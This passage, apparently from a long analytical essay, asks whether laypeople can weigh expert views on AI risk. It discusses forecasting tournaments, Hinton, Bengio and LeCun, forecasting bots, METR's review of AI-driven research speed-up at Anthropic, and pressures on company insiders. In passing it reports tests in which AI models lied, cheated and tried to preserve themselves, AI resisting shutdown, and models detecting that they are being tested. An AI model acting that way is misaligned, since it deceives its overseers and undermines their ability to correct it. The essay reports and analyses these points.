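If the 2027 question resolves to "yes", the median expert will score (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, compared with 0.25 for someone who guessed 50%. At least 90% of the experts would do worse than that person, because they gave a probability of 44.5% or less.

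Even 0.81 may be too favorable to the median expert. If the expert's 10% was spread evenly over the roughly 28 months before the deadline, it implied only about a 4% chance of success within the first year.

The three deadlines all depend on the same breakthrough, so they count as one test, which is weak evidence on its own. But the experts in the 2022 tournament made the same kind of mistake about the Mathematical Olympiad, and two such misses in a row suggest that experts underestimate AI's progress in mathematics in particular.

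Panellists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier-Stokes. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored his claim or dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Another, a mathematician, wrote that AI could apply known techniques but didn't seem capable of deeply creative work.

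A sensible layperson would probably have made the mistake of trusting the mathematicians over a chief executive with something to sell. Hassabis, one of the optimists, was right about the problem and roughly right about the date, but a different company solved it.

Even people at OpenAI were surprised. The company had its model try all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September 2026, a week before the announcement. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said (*OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, The Pioneer, 2026).

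People with better forecasting records didn't do better on this question either. Murphy and colleagues had past scores for 832 members of the public, based on 24 questions about other near-term events. Those with worse records tended to give AI a higher chance of solving a Millennium problem. The relationship was weak, and the reason may be that poor forecasters give higher numbers to dramatic events, which makes them more accurate when such an event happens, rather than that they know more about mathematics.

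This result counts against premise 2, that experts are much more accurate. Their knowledge of AI and mathematics gave them no measurable advantage over the public on a question well within their field.

### How long a task AI can finish

The public did worse on a question about software. METR measures an AI model's "80% time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. When the panel's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was an hour and a half. Participants forecast what the record would be at the end of the year and when a model would reach eight hours.

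| | Record at end of 2026 | Eight hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and not far below the other groups' medians.

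The longer-range answers differ much more. One panellist had noted in 2025 that METR's results implied the horizon was growing four- to tenfold each year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate was probably in that range. Even at fourfold growth, the horizon would go from 3.1 hours to 8 in about eight months. The experts' date of 2030 implies growth of roughly 25% a year from May 2026, and the public's date of 2037 implies about 9%.

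All three groups seem to have expected growth to slow abruptly, the public most of all, though the public may have been sceptical of the measure itself. Growth may well slow, but if the trend holds for even another year, the superforecasters will have been the closest, despite having no professional knowledge of AI.

Extending this trend requires only METR's published results and simple arithmetic, so it is a good candidate for a briefing. The organisers could show half the public participants the growth rate and the other half only the latest figure, then see how much of the seven-year gap with the experts remained.

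### What "23%" meant

A survey can easily misstate what experts believe, as happened with one of the panel's best-known results. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write a prize-winning novel, outperform any freelance software engineer and compress years of research into months or less. The average expert's answer for that scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues originally misreported as a 23% chance that it would happen.

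But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. That's a prediction about other people's opinions, and it can be very different from the probability of rapid progress:

expected share = chance of rapid progress × share who would choose it then + chance of anything else × share who would choose it anyway

Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 17% to choose it if it doesn't. Another gives it a 30% chance, and expects 60% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 7% if it doesn't. Both experts should answer 23%. An expert's answer is sure to match the chance they give rapid progress only if the whole panel would agree on the scenario, whatever happened.

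A writer known as titotal published a full explanation of the error, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and online announcement, according to commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The correction also affects the one general question on which the public seemed more excited than the experts, because the public's average of 26% was also a guess about how the panel would vote.

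The scenarios also lacked an option for people who expected AI to stall in 2025. The original summary described slow progress as a plateau near current abilities, but the full description included AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots that can make coffee in some homes.

A later survey led to a similar dispute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that a blog post by the institute left out important nuance about when superforecasters expect AI to beat their benchmark. Good Judgment's business depends on superforecasters, so it isn't neutral. But its advice to read the full report is sound, particularly for laypeople who want to rely on the experts' judgement, because an inaccurate summary can mislead them even when the experts are right.

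### Nine months of news

In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from its first survey about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. The table shows the average forecast among people who answered both times.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
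|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their answers most, and their distance from the experts shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The public barely changed their answers, and their distance from the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Most participants (74%) stayed within one point of their first answer.

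Nine months of watching what AI could do brought the views of superforecasters and experts closer together than four months of argument had in the 2022 tournament. The results of the laboratory trial with novices had a similar effect on forecasters of epidemics. But AI's impact and its risk are different subjects, since a technology can transform society without endangering it.

The superforecasters may also have been correcting a known mistake. In September 2025, between the two surveys, the institute published scores showing how badly they had underestimated AI. The public had no such scores to learn from and may have followed the news less closely.

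The organisers consider the question too subjective to resolve, so nobody will ever score these answers. The answers show who changed their minds, but not whether they were right to do so.

### Optimism about AI

The panel's spring 2026 survey also included questions about attitudes, such as whether AI would be good or bad for the United States overall over the next 20 years. The table gives the percentage of each group who chose each answer.

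| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The experts were more hopeful than the public about most things, but about two-thirds of each group thought AI would damage people's relationships. Most experts (58.3%) expected AI to make people better at making difficult decisions, while 36.9% of the public expected people to get better and 39% expected them to get worse.

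The public's greater pessimism about AI doesn't necessarily mean that it understands AI less. Whether someone calls AI's impact "positive" depends on how much they think each effect matters, as well as on which effects they predict. Two people can therefore agree on every prediction and still give opposite answers. For example, an economist and a call-centre worker might both expect AI to make customer service cheaper and eliminate most of the jobs in it. The economist would get cheaper service and keep a job, while the call-centre worker might lose theirs.

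The groups also differ in ways unrelated to knowledge of AI. In the panel's first survey, nearly four in five experts were men, and a similar share had a postgraduate degree. Education affects how people see other dangers, so it may explain part of the gap here.

Experts may also be more hopeful than the public because they liked AI before they chose to work on it. The superforecasters didn't choose careers in AI, yet a larger share of them than of the experts expected a positive impact, so a prior liking for AI can't be the only reason a group is more hopeful than the public. Superforecasters may, however, be comfortable enough to worry less about losing a job.

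Some attitude questions are closer to factual questions. Researchers could measure, at least in part, whether AI makes people better at solving problems, and the results might show that one group's answers were nearer the truth. But the survey didn't specify which problems, or whether people would have access to AI when they solved them. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey has the same limitation. As Murphy and colleagues point out, it asked for opinions about AI's impact over the next 20 years but did not tie them to measurable outcomes.

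## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun: can a layperson tell which expert to believe?

According to Premise 3 of the competence objection, laypeople can't close the gap with experts, even by listening to them and weighing what they say. Closing it that way is hardest when eminent experts contradict each other. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for developing the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio think advanced AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun thinks that fear is nonsense.

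### What the three believe

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. His main reason is that we have hardly any experience of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He gave the example of a baby controlling its mother, and in August 2025 he suggested trying to give AI something like a maternal instinct.

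Bengio worries most about AI agents with their own goals, particularly staying switched on. When he launched LawZero, a nonprofit research group, in June 2025, he pointed to tests in which AI models had lied, cheated and tried to preserve themselves. LawZero is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Bengio said in January 2026 that this work had made him much more optimistic, but he has also argued that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. This is a value judgement, so someone could reject it and still accept all his probabilities.

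LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He believes language models won't reach human-level intelligence, because they learn too little about the physical world from text and can't plan properly. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, to start a company whose systems are meant to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. He expects AI to surpass people eventually, but thinks engineers can design it to pursue only the goals we set, within guardrails it can't break.

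When Hinton proposed giving AI a maternal instinct, LeCun replied that he had been recommending something similar for years, with empathy and obedience to humans as the built-in rules. So both men think very capable AI will need such constraints, but they disagree about whether engineers will manage to build them.

### Two sets of tests for a novice

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who can't judge a subject directly could reasonably trust one rival expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence:

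1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well they answer the other's;
2. how many other experts agree with each;
3. what third parties think of each one's expertise, including formal credentials;
4. each one's interests and biases;
5. each one's record of past successes.

Goldman sees difficulties with all five. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she offers simpler criteria, which she says anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily apply. She argues that a layperson should check whether people are qualified in the field, honest and responsive to criticism, then accept what the vast majority of those who pass agree on.

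Her example was global warming, where such a majority exists. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until there is a consensus. Surveys of AI researchers find deep disagreement about catastrophic risk, so by her criteria a layperson can only suspend judgement about it. That layperson can still have reason to be cautious, because suspending judgement is different from assuming that AI is safe.

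### Judging the arguments

Goldman separates claims that only specialists can check from claims that anyone can. Much of the argument about AI risk is the second kind. LeCun says that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that the smartest people usually aren't in charge. A layperson can see that this is true, and can also follow the reply from instrumental convergence, that an AI might resist being switched off even if it had no wish to dominate. But nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a particular guardrail would work.

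LeCun's best-known argument against language models needs only school mathematics. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2023 he argued that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

With one such mistake per thousand tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about one time in 22,000. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that a model never goes back to fix a mistake. Today's models often do, and AI has produced long mathematical proofs that a computer has checked line by line. A numerate layperson could have spotted the assumption in 2023, but probably couldn't have known whether it was false.

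Goldman suggests that novices who can't follow the argument watch how the experts conduct it. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and the other never does the same, the first probably knows more. He warns against relying on fluency, since a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are.

An audience in Toronto had a good chance to try this test in June 2023, when Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether AI is an existential threat. The vote moved a few percentage points towards LeCun's side, but most of the audience still thought AI was an existential threat. Both pairs had plenty of replies to each other, so the test does little to show which pair to believe.

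### Two against one

Hinton and Bengio outnumber LeCun, but how much Bengio's warning adds to Hinton's depends on how Bengio came to agree with him. Goldman uses probability theory to show why.

Suppose a layperson thinks that an expert would warn of catastrophe 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it weren't. One warning doubles the odds that the danger is real, so someone who began at 50% should move to 67%. When a second expert agrees with the first, the odds change again:

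new odds = old odds × (chance of agreeing if the danger is real ÷ chance of agreeing if it isn't)

The table shows where the layperson should end up with three different kinds of second expert.

| Second expert | Agrees if danger is real | Agrees if it isn't | Layperson's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a view independently | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Is partly influenced by the first | 90% | 60% | 75% |
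| Follows the first either way | 90% | 90% | 67% |

Goldman describes a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence that the guru is right, even if there are a thousand of them. A follower who agrees only 40% of the time also adds no evidence if they're just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

Bengio and Hinton have worked in the same field for decades, and both began warning the public in 2023 after seeing what the same language models could do. But Bengio isn't Hinton's disciple, and Goldman would give Bengio's agreement some weight if it came from examining the case critically. Bengio has published long replies to the arguments against taking the risk seriously, so his warning probably adds something, though less than an independent one would. Sharing this background doesn't make everyone worried, since LeCun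 worked with Hinton as a young researcher in the 1980s and isn't.

Polling the whole field wouldn't tell a layperson which expert to believe. Goldman argues that when experts are split fairly evenly, a novice has no good reason to side with the larger group, because the smaller group may be more reliable or its members may be more independent of one another.

### Prizes and interests

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun share a Turing Award, so a layperson can't use it to choose between them. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but for his work on neural networks, not for his judgment of their risks. A layperson could instead look for people qualified to rate the three on risk, but would then have to choose the raters. AI safety researchers, for example, would probably favour Hinton and Bengio for the same reasons that they themselves worry about AI.

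Goldman thinks interests are among the easier things for a novice to find out. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. (Some of that gap may arise because companies choose to study their most promising drugs.)

By this test, LeCun deserves somewhat more suspicion than Hinton. LeCun spent twelve years at Meta and now has his own AI company, whereas Hinton gave up a job at Google and now warns about the technology he helped develop. The difference isn't large, because LeCun's new company gains more if people think language models are a dead end than if they think AI is safe. Bengio also has an interest, since he raises money for an institute that exists because AI may be dangerous.

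### Radiologists and a table

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can work out that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomer was right. Laypeople can check an expert's past predictions in the same way once the outcomes are known.

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, but both periods have now passed. In May 2025, the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) points to an August 2026 report that AI had transformed radiologists' work but hadn't replaced them.

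Hinton told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) gives him some support, noting that AI can analyse X-rays and other scans more accurately than doctors in some cases. But Hinton's advice was about how many radiologists to train, and a country that had followed it would now be badly short of them.

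LeCun's most famous miss is from January 2022. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because no text explains it. GPT-4 answered questions like this easily when it came out fourteen months later. LeCun may still be right that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world, but he had said that models couldn't learn this from text at all.

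Hinton and LeCun were each wrong in the direction of their present views. Hinton overestimated how fast AI would change the world, and LeCun underestimated what language models could do. LeCun's mistake seems more serious, because it concerned his own speciality and proved wrong so quickly, whereas Hinton's concerned hospitals as much as AI. Bengio's record is harder to judge because in 2023 he put superhuman AI roughly 5 to 20 years away, and that range doesn't begin until 2028.

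Two mistakes are very little evidence, especially when people remember them because they were mistakes. All three men also had a great success with neural networks, which they kept working on for years when most researchers thought them unpromising.

More importantly, neither of these forecasts was about danger. LeCun's error weakens his claim that language models are a dead end, and so his reasons for thinking that very capable AI is far off. But it is little evidence against his claim that engineers will be able to control such AI, which matters more to the risk of extinction.

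### Judging outside one's field

*Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, describes how experts pass judgement on questions outside their own field, where they lack the relevant evidence, the skill to assess it, or both. One of its examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who came to believe that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Hinton also trespassed when he talked about radiologists. He knew how quickly neural networks were improving at recognising images, but how many radiologists a hospital needs also depends on regulators, insurers, the demand for scans and the other work radiologists do.

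Trespassing doesn't explain LeCun's error about the table, which he made on home ground. Staying within one's field is no guarantee of being right.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) thinks that skill in building AI isn't the same as skill in judging its risks to society, and complains that many well-known sceptics have the wrong kind of expertise. He compares this to knowing all about cement, which doesn't necessarily teach someone where to put a building's emergency exits. He is just as critical of the public, complaining that anyone who has seen *Terminator* feels qualified to comment. So the competence objection isn't used only by people who think the public worries too much.

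Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, makes a good point about cement, but he also says that denying AI risk contradicts a scientific consensus. Surveys of AI researchers as a whole have found no such consensus. His analogy also implies that AI safety researchers have limited authority, since the chance of extinction depends partly on how governments and companies behave. Ballantyne calls questions that span several fields "hybridized", and almost everyone who tries to answer them has to judge matters outside their own expertise.

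Knowing how AI works still matters. Whether a guardrail survives further training and whether a model can detect that someone is testing it are questions about machine learning. Political scientists have to ask technical experts about them, because wrong answers will make their estimate of the overall risk wrong too, however well they understand governments.

A layperson can therefore reasonably give a lot of weight to what Hinton, Bengio and LeCun say about what AI systems can do and why, and much less to the single percentage for AI risk that each infers from this. That would be easier if interviewers asked them more about what the systems can do and why.

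### Splitting the difference

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether tests like Goldman's will reliably lead people to a better justified judgement. The case of the three laureates mostly supports this doubt, because the tests give Hinton and Bengio a slight edge on interests, and perhaps on track record, but offer little other guidance.

But this is weak support for premise 3. LeCun has all the technical knowledge a layperson lacks, and he can't settle the matter with Hinton either. A layperson also doesn't have to pick a winner. Take 15% as Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction and 0.01% as LeCun's, since he has called it less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Someone who thinks each man equally likely to be right gets:

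0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 0.01% ≈ 7.5%

They would have to give LeCun more than 93% of the weight to get an estimate below 1%, and the five tests don't justify that much confidence in him.

The result depends on the kind of average. Another common method converts both probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds and takes the square root, which gives about 0.4%. Ordinary averaging suits a case where one expert is right and we don't know which. The other method makes more sense if both experts are making rough estimates of the same thing and tend to be wrong by large factors. A layperson who can't decide between the methods is left with a range from 0.4% to 7.5%, which is wide but much narrower than the range between the two experts' estimates.

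### Asking a forecasting bot

Laypeople can now also consult AI systems built to make forecasts. A typical system searches the news, prompts one or more language models to reason about the question several times, and combines the answers into a probability.

The best forecasting bots are very good at short-run questions. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In summer 2026, the professionals won by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

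For a question with a fixed list of answers, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. A gap of 0.26 points means that the bots' probability for the right answer was typically about 99.7% of the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, which means the bots' probability was typically about 82% of the professionals'.

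A layperson's choice of bot matters a good deal. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the best ten and trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simpler bot, one AI model with a news search, placed 33rd against 1,130 people in Metaculus's spring 2026 Cup, but it also placed 33rd when compared with only the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

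Bots have improved since then. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with a company that makes a forecasting bot, but the summer Cup standings on 20 August support his view, with bots in first, fourth and fifth place. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that even a few top superforecasters were no longer confident they could beat the bots.

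### The dispute over ForecastBench

People disagree more about whether AI has caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

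Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. It also suggests that some AI systems may have copied crowd forecasts. For half its questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market or a similar crowd forecast, and one model's answers matched those prices almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.994. Both objections are reasonable, even though Good Judgment isn't neutral.

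*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether anyone had improved on the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. After a correction for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, while answering 50% every time would score 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but repeating it would have scored 70.9.

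So on a question with a busy prediction market, a layperson who copies the price, which is free to do, will do better than most AI systems on the benchmark. A better comparison would have people and AI answer the same questions at the same time, as Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* argues. Metaculus's contest does this, though Good Judgment points out that Metaculus's professionals aren't Good Judgment's superforecasters.

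We can't tell from these results whether a bot can judge the risk of extinction. The questions in Metaculus's contest resolve within months, and ForecastBench's have included whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Lange argues that people should not defer to an AI system on matters outside the area where it has been shown to be reliable, or when a comparably reliable authority disagrees with it. Extinction by 2100 is well outside that area for every forecasting bot.

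A layperson could more usefully ask a bot short-run questions that Hinton and LeCun would answer differently, such as whether a household robot will be able to clear a dinner table in an unfamiliar home by next year. A bot's estimate of extinction risk would depend heavily on what Hinton, LeCun and others have already written about it, so by Goldman's reasoning it would add little to hearing from them directly.

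## People inside AI companies: what they know and what they stand to gain

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun argue mainly from research that anyone can read. People at AI companies also have unpublished information, such as an unreleased model's test scores. If private information makes someone a better judge of AI risk, they should be among the best judges. But their employer can fire them, and many of them own shares in it, so a listener has to ask whether they would have made the same claim even if it were false.

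### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The clearest recent view of what insiders know comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, the nonprofit that ran the programming trials, investigated how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A large speed-up would leave safety researchers and governments less time to react to each new model.

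METR's project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team saw scores for models Anthropic hadn't released, but neither asked for nor received a chance to try those models.

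Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. The index alone is therefore fairly weak evidence for "twice as fast", but METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish.

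Even people with the private data had to judge what it meant. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build models) wasn't the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

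Employees were also unreliable judges of how much AI sped up their work. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems wise given an earlier trial in which programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### What Anthropic removed

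Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it did so to protect confidential information that might speed up other developers' work.

METR published a table of what it had seen but couldn't describe. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The missing details of bottlenecks are a serious loss, because readers need to know what might stop the acceleration to judge whether it will continue.

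Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to make faster progress. This argument is reasonable if fast progress is dangerous, since publishing the details would then increase the danger. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons led Anthropic to make a given redaction, and its staff may not always know either.

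### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. Its public message, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), was that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic was adding to its products and systems, and that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

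The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

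Anthropic's public statement was only narrowly true. There is an innocent explanation, since a cautious writer whose best estimate is just under the mark of two might well write "not yet". But the public version left out what readers most needed to know, that the company might already have passed that mark.

The threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" mattered because Anthropic had set it in its own safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already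 crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also found that the August report had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's wording changed in the autumn. Shortly before METR published, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

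METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because it was so small. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The insiders seem to have been right about the risk, but they gave the public poor evidence for it.

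### What outsiders could have worked out

People outside Anthropic could have noticed some of the acceleration but would have struggled to measure it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The scores of unreleased models made that conclusion much harder to defend.

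Other public data were ambiguous too. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around the time developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Another measure, based on unusual programming tasks, showed no acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

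That apparent acceleration can occur without either company growing faster than before. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If two companies start with equal revenue, and one grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold, their total revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of the total.

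Experts outside the company mostly guessed too low. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that if the report is right, AI is already speeding up research much more than he had realised. They study this question professionally, so their mistake is good evidence that private information gave insiders an advantage that technical training alone didn't.

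But part of that information was public, though people doubted it. In spring 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos had made its technical staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted this as a benefit equal to every employee doing everything four times as fast, and called that very unlikely.

A rough model that Cotra uses shows what the claim would have implied. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. To double the total while computing power still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three:

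1 + 3 = 2 × (1 + 1)

Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so tripling progress takes 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra then allows for new ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at about ten times. This is close to the 12 in Anthropic's staff polls, though both numbers are so rough that the match could be a coincidence.

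In the same model, the fourfold increase in work that Anthropic claimed would double progress in methods, because √4 = 2, and raise total progress from two units to three. A layperson who believed Anthropic in the spring and did this calculation would have expected progress at about 1.5 times the old rate, which is closer to METR's later estimate than Greenblatt's forecast was. This doesn't prove that the claim was true when Anthropic made it, and Redwood Research had good reason to be suspicious, since people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. But the outsiders' main difficulty was deciding whether to trust the company.

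### Shares and silence

AI companies often pay employees partly in shares. According to Reuters, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of their shares in October 2025, in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public a year later. An employee whose savings are mostly shares in one AI company would lose a lot of money if the public decided its products were too dangerous to sell.

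In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

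The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold much private information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal to create.

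The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline. An internal hotline may help a company fix problems, but the public doesn't learn about them that way.

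### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but didn't say which information or which policies. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

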